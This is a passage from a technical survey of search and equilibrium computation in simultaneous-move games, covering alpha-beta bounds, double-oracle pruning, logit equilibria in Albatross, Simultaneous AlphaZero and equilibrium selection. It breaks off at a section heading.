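This example uses the two-turn game from the opening section with the players' roles swapped, so the former column player chooses the row and every payoff *x* becomes 1 − *x*. If both players choose heads, they go on to play a round of matching pennies. The new row player wins at once if the choices differ and loses at once if both are tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
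| **Heads** | 0.5 (matching pennies) | 1 |
| **Tails** | 1 | 0 |

The search solves the second round first and writes its value, 0.5, into the root matrix. In the root matrix's solution, the row player shows heads with probability 2/3, which gives an expected value of 2/3 whichever action the column player chooses. This is the solution from the opening section, seen from the other player's side.

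Other ways of combining the same four cells give different values. Their average, 0.625, is what the row player would get on average if both players chose at random. If the row player commits first, the column player plays the same side, and the row player can get at most 0.5. If the column player commits first, the row player can always win and get 1.

The figures of 0.5 and 1 are wrong as estimates, but the true value lies between them, as in matching pennies. Bošanský and colleagues prove that the same holds for a whole tree. Raising the entries of a matrix never lowers its value, so if one player moves second at every turn, each backup keeps the result at or above the true value for that player. A program can therefore get a lower and an upper bound by running ordinary alpha-beta search twice, with a different player moving second each time.

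These bounds get looser as players have to guess at more points in the tree. In the example, the cell for two heads held the exact value of the second round. If the second round also has a first and a second mover, the bounds for the whole game become 0 and 1, which rule out nothing. When the two bounds agree, they equal the value, and the search doesn't need to solve a linear program.

### Pruning dominated actions

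*Alpha-Beta Pruning for Games with Simultaneous Moves* (Saffidine, Finnsson and Buro, 2012) was the first paper to extend alpha-beta pruning to these games. Its method, simultaneous move alpha-beta, stores a pessimistic and an optimistic bound on the value of every matrix cell. It prunes a row when some mixture of the other rows, valued at their pessimistic bounds, is at least as good in every column as that row valued at its optimistic bounds. Checking this requires solving a separate linear program.

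In some cases, the search can prune just as it does in chess. Suppose one of the row player's moves is worth 5, and the other leads to a position where the column player has a reply that limits the row player to at most 4. The rest of that position cannot change the row player's choice, so the search skips it.

In the bidding game Goofspiel, with seven cards each and a known order of prizes, full search expanded 2.58 million positions in 247 seconds. Simultaneous alpha-beta at its most aggressive setting expanded only 758,000 positions, 29 per cent as many, but took 324 seconds because it solved 4.07 million linear programs. Its fastest setting computed fewer bounds and finished in 238 seconds, 4 per cent less time than full search.

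The method also misses actions that it could safely ignore. Saffidine and colleagues give an example with three actions per player:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| **Middle** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The only equilibrium is middle against centre, with a value of 3. No row or column is dominated, since each of the others is the best choice in some case, so the method still has to fill in all nine cells. Bounds from alternating play give the value immediately, because the row player can secure 3 by moving first with middle, and the column player can hold the row player to 3 by moving first with centre.

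### Starting small and adding replies

Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2013), in *Using Double-Oracle Method and Serialized Alpha-Beta Search for Pruning*, combined those bounds with the double-oracle method, which starts from a few actions and adds others only when they turn out to be useful. At each node the program

1. solves a small matrix containing only the actions added so far;
2. finds each player's best reply to the other's strategy, out of all the actions available;
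3. adds these replies to the small matrix, and stops once neither player has a reply that does better.

Suppose the root matrix of the two-turn example has a third row and a third column:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R1** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **R2** | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **R3** | 0.4 | 0.3 | ? |

The program starts with R1 and C1. It adds R2, the best reply to C1, and then C2, the column player's best reply to R2. The small matrix now has the familiar solution, with a value of 2/3. R3 earns only 0.37 against the column player's mixture, and C3 would give the row player 0.87, so neither belongs in the solution. The search ends without evaluating the position behind the question mark.

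In a 3 by 3 matrix this saves one cell. If each player has 100 actions and mixes two of them in equilibrium, a program that tried the right actions first could skip 9,604 of the 10,000 cells. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* applies the same idea to Diplomacy, which has far too many possible orders to list.

The alpha-beta bounds save more work in the search for best replies. Suppose the program has not yet computed the two known cells of R3, but alpha-beta shows that they are worth at most 0.6 and 0.7. Against the column player's mixture, R3 earns at most 0.63, which is less than the 0.67 that R1 and R2 earn. The program rejects R3 without solving either position.

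### Why pruning saves less than in chess

At best, alpha-beta reduces the effective number of moves per position to its square root, so a chess program can look twice as far ahead in the same time. The same saving is possible in simultaneous games when they have an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes and the search tries the best actions first. If each player has *m* actions, the two alpha-beta searches then examine on the order of $m^d$ positions instead of $m^{2d}$.

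Mixed strategies remove much of this saving, because a bound is enough to reject a move but not to set a probability. In the two-turn example, if the second round has value *a*, the right probability of heads at the root is 1/(2 − *a*). Knowing only that *a* lies between 0 and 1 places this probability between one half and 1, so a program has to solve the second round exactly to find it. The same is true of every cell whose row and column both have positive probability in equilibrium, and again inside each of those positions.

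The pruning also takes time. In the worst case, the double-oracle program adds one action at a time and solves a linear program after each addition. When payoffs are drawn independently at random between 0 and 1, no move is good or bad in general, and one result gives no information about its neighbours. The 2013 program fully evaluated fewer than half of the positions in large games of this kind, but took over 40 per cent longer than full search.

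### Solving whole games

In 2016 Bošanský and colleagues compared exact and sampling methods on the same set of games. In their first test, they allowed enough time to solve each game completely. The table gives the times for plain backward induction (which solves every matrix), backward induction with alpha-beta bounds, and the double-oracle version with the same bounds.

| Game | Plain backward induction | With alpha-beta bounds | Double oracle with bounds |
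|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 7 cards, win or lose | over 2.5 hours | under 4 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| Pursuit on a 5 by 5 grid, 6 moves | over 13 hours | 10 minutes | under 3 minutes |
| Oshi-Zumo, 13 coins | almost 2 hours | 1.5 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| Tron, 6 by 6 board | about 30 minutes | 0.6 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| Random games, 4 actions, 7 turns | almost 3.5 hours | almost 3 hours | 80 minutes |

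In pursuit, Oshi-Zumo and Tron, the double-oracle version took less than 2 per cent of the plain method's time. The saving is smaller in games that need mixed strategies more often. The Oshi-Zumo and Tron games tested have an equilibrium in single actions, so two alpha-beta searches can solve them. With 15 or more coins, Oshi-Zumo needs mixed strategies near the start, and solving it with 18 coins took about an hour. The random games in the table have good and bad moves, unlike those in the 2013 test, but about 70 per cent of their positions need a mixed strategy. On these games, the fastest method still took more than a third of the plain method's time.

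When Goofspiel pays the difference in points instead of a win or a loss, the two bounds agree less often. Solving the seven-card game this way took nearly 13 minutes. Putting the prizes in a random order also makes the game harder to solve. The seven-card tree then has more than 10¹¹ nodes, and the fastest program could solve the game only up to six cards.

Sampling did much worse than exact search in this setting. In Oshi-Zumo with ten coins and payoffs of −1, 0 or 1, the exact search programs with pruning found the solution in 0.73 seconds. After 500 seconds of sampling, the distance from equilibrium (the two players' exploitability added together) was 0.29 for SM-OOS, just over 1 for regret matching, 1.50 for decoupled UCT and 1.88 for Exp3. The sampling programs kept trying all ten opening bids and could not prove that one was best. Exact search also needs far less memory, because it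 works through one branch at a time, while SM-OOS stores the tree it grows.

### One second per move

Most games of interest are too large to solve, so a program has to stop at a fixed depth and rely on an evaluation function. Bošanský and colleagues gave the double-oracle program one second per move in much larger games. It searched one turn ahead, then two, and so on until time ran out. It also kept its results between moves. After a search to depth *d* and one move by each player, the new position already has a solution of depth *d* − 1, so the next search can often start at depth *d*.

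The opponents were the four sampling programs, which used random playouts to the end of the game. The table shows the double-oracle program's win rate over at least 1,000 games per pairing, with a draw counting as half a win.

| Game | vs SM-OOS | vs decoupled UCT | vs Exp3 | vs regret matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, 13 cards, random prize order | 27% | 36% | 26% | 26% |
| Oshi-Zumo, 50 coins | 79% | 78% | 85% | 84% |
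| Random games, 15 turns | 57% | 50% | 53% | 51% |
| Tron, 13 by 13 board | 78% | 54% | 67% | 65% |
| Pursuit, 10 by 10 grid (average of both roles) | 56% | 42% | 63% | 48% |
| Oshi-Zumo, all with the same evaluation | 63% | 12% | 53% | 62% |
| Tron, all with the same evaluation | 50% | 43% | 53% | 46% |

The exact program clearly failed at Goofspiel. It won only 67 per cent of its games against an opponent that played at random, while the sampling programs won 77 to 86 per cent. Its evaluation function for this game depends mainly on the cards left in each hand. The program did almost as badly when both players knew the order of the prizes, so the random order was not the cause.

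In Oshi-Zumo and Tron the evaluation functions were much better. The one for Tron counts the squares that each player can reach first. With these functions, the exact program beat every sampler that relied on playouts. But when the samplers replaced their playouts with the same evaluation, decoupled UCT won 88 per cent of its games against the exact program in Oshi-Zumo and 57 per cent in Tron. Much of the exact program's lead had therefore come from its evaluation function, not from solving matrices.

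Bošanský and colleagues ran the equal-knowledge test only in these two games, where players rarely need a mixed strategy, which suits UCT. It is therefore unclear how the methods would compare with equal knowledge in a game such as Goofspiel, where players have to mix at every stage. All of these figures also measure wins against particular opponents. As with Littman's soccer programs, a program can do well on that measure and still lose every game to an opponent trained to beat it.

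More time generally favoured the samplers. Increasing the limit from one second to five gave them five times as many simulations, but was seldom enough for the exact program to finish searching another full turn. In Goofspiel, each player starts with 13 cards, so the first turn has 169 joint actions and, with 12 possible next prizes, leads to about 2,000 positions. In Tron, however, the exact program gained from extra time against the playout-based samplers.

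Convergence in small games was a poor guide to strength in large ones. SM-OOS got closest to equilibrium of all the samplers in the small games but was the weakest in the random games and in Tron with playouts. One reason was its large multipliers, which gave its regret estimates at the root of 13-card Goofspiel 50 to 120 times the variance of regret matching's. In the random games, only about 3,000 of its 20,000 simulations per second changed the regrets at the root, because the rest included a move that its own strategy would never make.

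Becker and Sunberg have since combined the two approaches by running a solver on the matrix at each node of a tree that grows by simulation. Their search still explores at random, and their guarantee allows about the same error as SM-MCTS-A's, an error that grows with the square of the game's depth.

### What depth costs

With *J* joint actions per turn, a full search to depth *d* evaluates $J^d$ positions and solves $1 + J + \dots + J^{d-1}$ matrices. Two snakes in Battlesnake have nine joint actions, so a three-turn search evaluates 729 positions and solves 91 matrices, and a four-turn search evaluates 6,561 and solves 820. With 100 actions per player, a two-turn search evaluates 100 million positions. In the seven-card Goofspiel test of Saffidine and colleagues, full search spent three quarters of its time solving the matrices' linear programs.

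Each additional player multiplies *J* again. With more than two players, the linear program no longer applies, because it assumes that one player's gain is the other's loss. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits Fink with extending Shapley's proof that an equilibrium exists to games with several players, whose interests need not be opposed. Such games can have several equilibria, though, and a search program has to choose among them.

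### What the leaf estimates decide

The search computes every value above the leaves from the leaf estimates and the results of finished games. If each estimate is off by at most *e*, the bound used in Shapley's proof applies at every level, so the root value is also off by at most *e*. Errors in the leaf estimates do not add up as the search gets deeper, unlike the exploration errors in SM-MCTS.

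Estimation errors can add up over the course of a game. If the estimates are wrong by at most *e*, playing the root's strategy gives up at most 2*e* compared with perfect play. The program then searches again at the next turn with fresh estimates and may give up another 2*e*. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and estimates that are wrong by up to 0.1, the bounds for ten turns add up to 2, which is more than the whole range of payoffs, so the bound is of little use in long games.

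Actual losses are usually much smaller. Suppose the program in the two-turn example searches only one turn ahead and estimates the second round at 0.6 instead of 0.5. It then plays heads with probability 0.71 instead of 0.67, and an opponent who knows this can hold it to 0.643, so an error of 0.1 in the estimate leads to a loss of 0.024.

Searching deeper helps when later positions are easier to judge, when more lines reach the end of the game, or when the game may end on any turn, but depth alone does not improve the worst case. If each turn has at least a 10 per cent chance of ending the game, searching three turns ahead reduces the largest error in the estimates to at most 73 per cent of its original size. In a game that always runs its full length, a deep search can still play badly if its estimates at the depth limit are poor.

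The evaluation functions of 2016 were short, handwritten formulas. Albatross, the Battlesnake program, takes its leaf values from a neural network and solves its matrices for a logit equilibrium. *Offline Nash Solvers Meet Online Tree Search in Multi-Agent Games on Graphs* gets its estimates by solving smaller games exactly in advance. On a map with 100 points, one pursuer and one evader have 10,000 positions, two pursuers and one evader have a million, and three pursuers and two evaders have ten billion. Shapley's recursion needs one linear program per position in every round, so the method applies it only to games with one or two pursuers and a single evader.

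It can estimate the value of a position in the full game by dividing the agents into such groups and adding up the groups' values. Three pursuers and two evaders allow six divisions, and the pursuers' side takes the one with the highest total. The sum leaves out cooperation between groups, so the estimates are least reliable where pursuers from different groups need to work together. The search above the leaves has to make up for this, since it considers joint moves by the whole team.

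## Which equilibrium to back up and learn from

Fixed-depth search depends on its leaf estimates, and short handwritten formulas give poor estimates in many games. For turn-based games, AlphaZero gets its estimates by training a network on the results of its own searches. The same method works in simultaneous games, except that the search returns an equilibrium and the network learns from its strategies and value. A payoff matrix can have more than one equilibrium, and a tiny change in the payoffs can replace one with another, so the choice of equilibrium affects what the network learns.

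### The training loop

Albatross, the Battlesnake program of Mahlau and colleagues, trains on games against itself. At every position it does the following:

1. It runs a fixed-depth search, with the network estimating the last positions.
2. It stores the root's strategies and value.
3. It draws a move for each player from those strategies and plays it.

Training then moves the network's policy towards the stored strategies and its value estimate towards the stored value. AlphaZero instead trained its value estimate on the final result of the game.

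A value from the search is less noisy than a game result, but it rests on the network's own leaf estimates. Yu points out that a network which has drifted can then confirm its own bias. PokaiTrainer, the doubles Pokémon program, therefore mixes the two for the positions it actually played, using

$$y=(1-\lambda)\,V+\lambda z$$

where *V* is the value from the search, *z* is the result of the game (1, 0 or −1) and λ sets the weight of the result. Each search has also solved many positions below the root, and PokaiTrainer trains on a sample of those too. Nobody played them, so they have no game result, and their targets come from the search alone. Because self-play rarely reaches lopsided positions, the program also creates some by altering a live position, for example by changing a Pokémon's health, and playing on from there.

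PokaiTrainer first learned to imitate 2.56 million human decisions, then trained through 32 rounds of self-play. With the same search, the network that had only imitated people won 19.5 per cent of its games against the final network. Eight more rounds brought no clear gain. The program won 59 per cent of 150 best-of-three sets against people on a public ranking site, but its network still overrates positions early in the game. Neither more training nor deeper search corrected this. Yu suspects that chance is responsible, since each turn can have hundreds of outcomes and the result of one game is therefore weak evidence of how good a position was.

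### Why a Nash equilibrium makes an unsteady target

Suppose the network estimates that a player's two actions are worth 0.50 and 0.51 whatever the opponent does. In a Nash equilibrium, the player always takes the second action. If the next round of training swaps the estimates, the player always takes the first. A change of 0.01 in each estimate, well within a typical network's error, has moved the first action's policy target from 0 to 1.

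The value barely changes, since the best action is worth 0.51 in both cases. In any two-player zero-sum matrix, small changes in the cells never cause a large change in the value. The instability therefore affects the strategies the network learns but not the values the search passes up the tree.

When two actions have exactly equal value, every mixture of them is equally good, and the solver has to pick one mixture. Mahlau and colleagues use a solver that goes through the sets of actions each player might use, smallest first, and checks whether an equilibrium with those actions exists. With three actions each, there are 49 combinations of sets. The solver stops if it finds an equilibrium in which each player uses only one action, so an exact tie also tends to produce a probability of 0 or 1.

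Small payoff changes don't make the equilibrium jump in every matrix. In matching pennies, changing one payoff by 0.01 shifts the equilibrium probabilities by less than 0.01. The jumps come from ties and near-ties, which are common when several moves are equally safe.

### The logit equilibrium

In a logit equilibrium, player *i* plays action *a* with probability

$$\sigma_i(a)=\frac{e^{\tau u_i(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\tau u_i(b)}}$$

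where $u_i(a)$ is the action's expected payoff against the other players' strategies and τ is the rationality parameter. This rule is called a smooth best response, and the players are in a logit equilibrium when all of them are using it against one another. At τ = 0 everyone plays at random. As τ grows, each player comes closer to always taking the best action. Mahlau and colleagues call τ the temperature and use values from 0 to 10. (In much of machine learning, a higher temperature means more random play, which is the opposite.)

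With τ = 10, the player with estimates of 0.50 and 0.51 chooses the second action with probability 0.525. If the estimates swap, the probability falls to 0.475, so the policy target moves by 0.05 instead of 1.

This stability costs some payoff, because the player sometimes takes the worse action. With two actions and τ = 10, the cost depends on the gap between them:

| Gap in payoff | Probability of the better action | Average loss |
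|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.525 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.003 |

The loss peaks at 0.028, when the gap is about 0.13. It is smaller for small gaps because the actions are almost equally good, and for large gaps because the player rarely picks the worse action. With *m* actions, the loss is at most ln(*m*)/τ, or 0.11 for three actions at τ = 10. A larger τ reduces the loss but brings back the jumps. At τ = 100, swapping values of 0.50 and 0.51 moves an action's probability from 0.73 to 0.27.

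Logit play also differs from Nash play when the equilibrium is mixed. In the opening matrix of the two-turn game from the first section, the row player gets 0.5 for two heads, 1 for two tails and 0 for a mismatch. In the Nash equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 0.667, and the value is 0.333. In the logit equilibrium at τ = 10, the row player shows heads with probability 0.61 and the column player with probability 0.70. The value is 0.331, close to the Nash value because the two players' errors nearly cancel. The row player's strategy is still slightly worse than the Nash strategy, because an opponent who always shows heads holds it to 0.306, which makes its exploitability 0.028.

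### Solving with shrinking steps

The solver starts with every player choosing evenly among their actions. It then repeatedly computes each player's smooth best response to the others and moves the player's strategy part of the way towards it:

$$\sigma_i^{t+1}=\sigma_i^t+\alpha_t\left(\mathrm{SBR}_i(\sigma_{-i}^t)-\sigma_i^t\right)$$

Here SBR is the smooth best response, $\sigma_{-i}$ stands for the other players' strategies, and $\alpha_t$ is the size of step *t*. The method is known as stochastic fictitious play.

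Large steps can prevent the strategies from converging. If the players in the opening matrix move the whole way each time ($\alpha_t=1$), the row player's probability of heads goes from 0.5 to 0.08, then to 0.98, and eventually settles into a cycle of two steps near 0.99 and two near 0. Near the equilibrium of this matrix, steps smaller than about 0.16 reduce the error and larger ones increase it. The solver therefore shrinks its steps, but slowly enough that the strategies can still reach the equilibrium. The standard requirement is that $\alpha_t$ falls to zero while the sum of the steps grows without limit.

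Mahlau and colleagues compared four step schedules on 100,000 random two-player games with six actions each, some zero-sum, some cooperative and some neither. The schedule 1, ½, ½, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and so on did best in every case. Albatross runs it for 150 iterations per matrix. Its steps add up to about 17, compared with 5.6 for the simpler schedule 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, so the strategies can move further from a poor start.

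In a two-player zero-sum game, the logit equilibrium is unique and the method finds it. Convergence is not guaranteed in games that are not zero-sum, although Mahlau and colleagues cite a proof that the method converges under any step-size schedule meeting the standard requirement. In 1964 Shapley constructed a game in which players who always best-respond to the average of past play cycle forever, and averaging past play amounts to steps of 1/*t*, which meet the requirement.

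### The Albatross comparison

The 2024 comparison by Mahlau and colleagues, described in the section on joint actions, covered six search methods. Four grow a tree by sampling: MCTS with decoupled UCT, MCTS with Exp3, MCTS with regret matching, and SM-OOS. The other two search to a fixed depth and solve each matrix, one for a Nash equilibrium and the other for a logit equilibrium with τ = 10. In decoupled UCT, the network's policy also guided each player's exploration. The networks trained for one day in Tron and two days in each form of Battlesnake. They played against an opponent that used 2,000 search iterations and no network. It judged positions mainly by how many squares each snake could reach before the others.

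Logit backups outperformed the alternatives by a large margin in two-player Battlesnake and narrowly in the four-player game. Regret matching and SM-OOS performed best in Tron, where Exp3 and the Nash version of fixed-depth search were the weakest methods.

The clearest evidence for the logit equilibrium comes from Tron, where the two fixed-depth programs differed only in how they solved each matrix, and the Nash version did worse. But training time was fixed, so a slower solver would also have produced fewer games to learn from, which could explain part of the difference. The Nash version was not tested in Battlesnake, so the large margin with two snakes only shows an advantage over sampling methods.

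All three games are also similar: each player has about three useful moves, and a full search a few turns deep takes little compute. The results don't show how well logit backups would work with 100 actions per player, where 2,000 evaluations are too few for fixed-depth search to fill in even one matrix. The tests used only one search budget for the opponent and measured reward against that opponent, not exploitability. Such a test can miss large differences. PokaiTrainer's two versions, for example, were even against each other but performed very differently against an informed opponent.

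In a separate test of stability, Mahlau and colleagues trained a network for 15 hours on a 5 by 5 Battlesnake board and saved copies along the way. They then took a position in which moving up and moving right are equally good for one snake, and computed that snake's probability of moving up with each saved network. In the Nash equilibrium, this probability swung between 0 and 1 as training went on, while in the logit equilibrium with τ = 5 it changed much less. This confirms that the jumps happen with a real network, but the test used only one position, chosen because it had a tie, and did not measure whether steadier targets lead to stronger play.

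### Playing against weaker opponents

Albatross tries to exploit opponents' mistakes, which an equilibrium strategy does not do on purpose. It treats τ as a measure of how well each opponent plays, and trains two networks. The first learns logit play for every τ between 0 and 10, and so imitates players of different strengths. The second learns a smooth best response to the first, given each opponent's τ.

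During a game, Albatross estimates an opponent's τ from their moves. Suppose an opponent keeps facing two actions worth 0.6 and 0.4 and takes the better one three times out of four. The τ that makes these choices most likely is ln(3)/0.2, or about 5.5. The estimate settles after 20 to 30 moves, so the method is of little use in shorter games.

Albatross scored higher than the AlphaZero version against decoupled UCT programs with small search budgets, and about the same against strong ones. Both had the same total training time, but Albatross had to split it between two networks. In Overcooked, a cooperative game where two players cook soup, Albatross scored 37.6 per cent more on average than the previous best method when its partner was a program trained to imitate people.

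### Simultaneous AlphaZero

Becker and Sunberg's Simultaneous AlphaZero still targets the Nash equilibrium and approaches it by sampling. Its first version, from December 2025, stored an estimate for every joint action and added a bonus for those with few visits, much as PUCT does for single moves. In every simulation, it solved the matrix with these bonuses and sampled a joint action from the solution, then solved the matrix again without them to get the value to back up. The network had a value output and a policy output for each player.

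The latest version replaces the repeated solving with regret matching, and the network now predicts regrets as well. When the search adds a node, it does three things:

1. It generates the position after every joint action and fills the node's matrix with the network's value estimates.
2. It sets each action's starting regret to the network's predicted average regret multiplied by a number of imaginary rounds, *m*.
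3. It sets the starting average strategy from the network's prediction in the same way.

The node then behaves as if it had already played *m* rounds. Each real simulation draws both actions by regret matching, with some random exploration, and updates the regrets. After the search, the network trains on the root's average payoff, average strategy and average regrets. The first version trained the value on the rewards from the rest of the game.

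Starting from predicted regrets helps only if the predictions are good. For a node that then plays *T* real rounds, Becker and Sunberg prove

$$\text{average regret}\;\le\;\frac{\Delta\sqrt{|A|}}{\sqrt{m+T}}+\frac{m}{m+T}\,(2\delta_u+\delta_R)$$

where Δ is the range of the payoffs, |*A*| is the player's number of actions, $\delta_u$ is the largest difference between the payoffs the regrets came from and the payoffs now, and $\delta_R$ is the largest error in the predicted regrets. The first term is the ordinary regret-matching bound with *m* extra rounds. The second is the price of starting from the wrong place.

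With four actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 100 real rounds, a node with no imaginary rounds has a bound of 0.2. Adding 300 imaginary rounds lowers the first term to 0.1, so the total is 0.14 if $2\delta_u+\delta_R$ is 0.05. If that sum is 0.2, the total is 0.25, which is worse than the bound without the network. The two bounds are equal when the sum is about 0.13. As the number of real rounds grows, the effect of any fixed number of imaginary rounds vanishes and the usual long-run guarantee holds.

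Under regret matching, the strategy still jumps between near-equal actions. If two actions have payoffs of 0.50 and 0.51, it soon plays only the second, and swapping the payoffs makes it play only the first. But the average regrets change by only about 0.01, so they are a steadier learning target for a network than the strategy.

### How errors build up over training

In each round of training, the search improves on the network's values and the network then learns the improved values imperfectly. Becker and Sunberg bound the error that remains after many rounds. Suppose payoffs lose a factor γ of their weight with each turn, the search looks *D* turns ahead, and the largest errors in any position are $\varepsilon_{\text{search}}$ for the search and $\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}$ for the network's learning. The error in the values then settles at no more than

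$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{search}}+\varepsilon_{\text{fit}}}{1-\gamma^{D}}$$

For γ = 0.95, this multiplies the errors by 20 if the search looks one turn ahead and by 7 if it looks three turns ahead. Deeper search therefore greatly reduces the effect of the network's errors, but not the effect of exploration, because the search error grows in proportion to depth. With 5 per cent exploration and payoffs between 0 and 1, exploration alone contributes 1.0 to the bound at one turn and 1.05 at three. Since payoffs can differ by at most 1, a bound this large guarantees nothing, though actual errors may be far smaller.

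A program can measure its average error on a sample of positions, but not its largest error over all positions. Becker and Sunberg therefore give a second bound for average errors, which holds only if the search does not concentrate too heavily on positions that are rare in training. Their measure of this concentration is a sum over all joint actions. For the usual root-mean-square error, it multiplies the error by at least $\sqrt{J}$ per turn of depth, where *J* is the number of joint actions, and the bound needs $\gamma\sqrt{J}$ to be below 1. Even with two joint actions, γ must be below 0.71. At the discount factors that programs normally use, the second bound does not apply to any game in which both players have a choice.

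### Pursuit and satellite tracking

Becker and Sunberg test the method on two problems with continuous positions and no chance events. In one, a pursuer chases an evader, and both move like cars that cannot turn sharply. In the other, a satellite in low orbit tries to keep a second satellite in view while the target manoeuvres to escape. The Earth can block the view, and the observer also needs the target to be sunlit and prefers not to look straight towards the Sun. In one learned escape, the target drops to a lower orbit, where it moves faster, and slips behind the Earth.

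In the December 2025 version, the researchers trained opponents to exploit the program. On the satellite problem, the network's policy became harder to exploit with training, and adding search during play made it harder still. On the pursuit problem, they reported exploitability for increasing numbers of search iterations. In the latest version, they play three kinds of search against each other: one without a network, one with learned values only, and one with learned values, regrets and strategies. The two that used a network generally did better than the one without. This is good evidence that the learned values and regrets save simulations, but the action sets are finite and small, and each node still needs a network estimate for every joint action. With 100 actions per player, adding one node would take 10,000 estimates. Becker and Sunberg list the growing computation required by the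 joint action space as a limitation.

### Several equilibria with different values

All of these methods rely on the fact that every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game gives the same payoffs. Kearns, Mansour and Singh (2013), in *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games*, add that if each player takes their strategy from a different equilibrium, the combined strategies are still an equilibrium. A program can back up whichever equilibrium its solver finds.

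Neither property holds in general once there are more players or their interests are not opposed. Mahlau and colleagues give an example in which both players receive the same payoff:

| | Partner: A | Partner: B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | 0 |
| **B** | 1 | 2 |

Both players choosing A is an equilibrium worth 4, and both choosing B is an equilibrium worth 2. A third equilibrium, in which the row player chooses A with probability 0.2 and the partner with probability 0.4, is worth 1.6. If the row player plays A, expecting the first equilibrium, and the partner plays B, expecting the second, both get 0.

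The row player can guarantee an expected payoff of at most 1.6, whatever its partner does, by choosing A with probability 1/5. Both pure-strategy equilibria give it more than that. In a zero-sum game, the row player's equilibrium payoff would equal the amount it can guarantee.

The choice also affects earlier turns. Suppose one turn before this matrix, a player can end the game with a payoff of 3 for each player. If the search backs up 4, the player should continue, and if it backs up 2 or 1.6, the player should stop.

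Kearns and colleagues showed that a search can handle multiple equilibria if it fixes a rule for choosing one equilibrium from any matrix. If the game has a fixed length, applying the rule at every node, starting from the last turn, produces strategies that form an equilibrium of the whole game. As in fixed-depth search, each matrix contains the payoffs that later play will produce, so no player gains by deviating at any turn. Different rules lead to different equilibria, and the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of positions. The result assumes that all players use the same rule, which is true of copies of one program in self-play but may not be true of four Battlesnake programs by different programmers.

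### Learning when the values can jump

When a game has several equilibria, a small error can cause a large change in the value as well as the strategy. Suppose one equilibrium gives the row player 4 and the column player 1, another gives them 1 and 4, and the rule selects the equilibrium with the higher total. The totals are equal, so a payoff error of 0.01 determines which one the rule selects, and the row player's value switches between 4 and 1. This makes the network's value target as unstable as its policy target.

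Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q learning rule backs up a Nash equilibrium of each matrix in a simultaneous-move game. Learning can diverge if the players select different equilibria for their backups, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The proofs that Nash-Q converges need strong assumptions. The first version of the proof required the whole game to have only one equilibrium, and even this turned out to be insufficient, according to *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020).

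The problem gets worse in longer games, because outside zero-sum games backups are not guaranteed to shrink the error in the starting values. *Robustness and sample complexity of model-based MARL for general-sum Markov games* (2021) gives this as the reason that algorithms for zero-sum games fail elsewhere. Kearns and colleagues constructed a game without a fixed length in which repeated backups never converge. In such games, even correct values for each joint action do not always determine the equilibrium strategies, so a network that learns only values can lack information the program needs to play.

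### Does a logit equilibrium solve the selection problem?

When τ is small, the logit equilibrium is unique in every game, so there is no need to choose between equilibria. At larger τ there can be several. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and both get 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. Up to τ = 1, the only logit equilibrium is for both to choose evenly. Above that there are three, and at τ = 10 they lie close to the game's three Nash equilibria: both always heads, both always tails, and both choosing evenly. Mahlau and colleagues use τ = 10 for strong play, which is therefore high enough to allow several equilibria, and they note that their solver can reach different ones from different starting points.

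*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2026) uses a standard method to select one equilibrium. It starts at τ = 0, where the only solution is to play every action with equal probability, and raises τ in small steps, starting each calculation from the previous solution. In the matrix with payoffs of 4 and 2, this leads to the better equilibrium because A is the better action against a partner who chooses at random.

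The method can also lead to the worse equilibrium. Suppose hunting a stag gives each player 4 if both do it and 0 to a player who tries alone, while hunting a hare always gives 3. Against a random partner, the stag is worth 2 and the hare 3, so the method leads both players to hunt hares, although both would get more by hunting the stag together. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the same tendency in players who learn independently with some noise. They settle on the safe equilibrium instead of the one with the highest payoff.

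### Harder computation and other targets

Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum matrix game in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for other two-player matrix games. Finding one equilibrium in them is PPAD-complete, and most researchers believe that PPAD-complete problems have no fast general method. With three or more players, the solver in the Albatross study has to solve a nonlinear program for each set of actions it tries, and the running time of Kearns and colleagues' algorithm grows exponentially with the number of players.

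Garrido-Merchán concludes that no procedure reaches a Nash equilibrium in every game of this kind, and that a program should aim at something it can attain. Such targets include the coarse correlated equilibrium that low-regret play approaches, the best total payoff if one designer controls all the players' rewards, and a best response to a particular population of opponents. A game with more than two players keeps the useful properties of two-player zero-sum games if it consists of separate two-player contests whose payoffs sum to zero overall. Four-player Battlesnake does not have this form, because the survivors share a reward when a snake dies, and each one's share depends on how many are left.

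Albatross takes the third route, with a population of players who follow a logit equilibrium at different levels of τ. A single τ per opponent can describe how often they err but not which equilibrium they expect. In the matrix with payoffs of 4 and 2, a partner who always plays B is following a valid equilibrium, but Albatross scores B by its payoff in the equilibrium Albatross has learned, and so assigns the partner the lowest rationality it allows. In Diplomacy, human players share conventions that a program cannot derive from the rules, so researchers have instead anchored the search to records of how people play.

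## Searching only a shortlist of moves

A power in Diplomacy can have 10²⁴ actions, so a search has to leave out nearly all of them. Usually, a policy network trained to predict what a strong player would do proposes a shortlist of *k* actions for each player, and the search solves the game as if no other actions were legal. In a two-player game where each player has 100 actions, shortlists of ten cut the matrix from 10,000 cells to 100, so 2,000 simulations reach a depth of about 1.7 turns instead of 0.8.

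The network has to predict which actions matter before the search has evaluated any of them. If both players' shortlists contain every action used in some equilibrium of the full game, the restricted game has the correct value, because removing unused actions leaves that equilibrium in place. Even then, the solver may return a different equilibrium of the restricted game, one that an opponent could exploit only with an action missing from the shortlist.

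### Rock-paper-scissors without scissors

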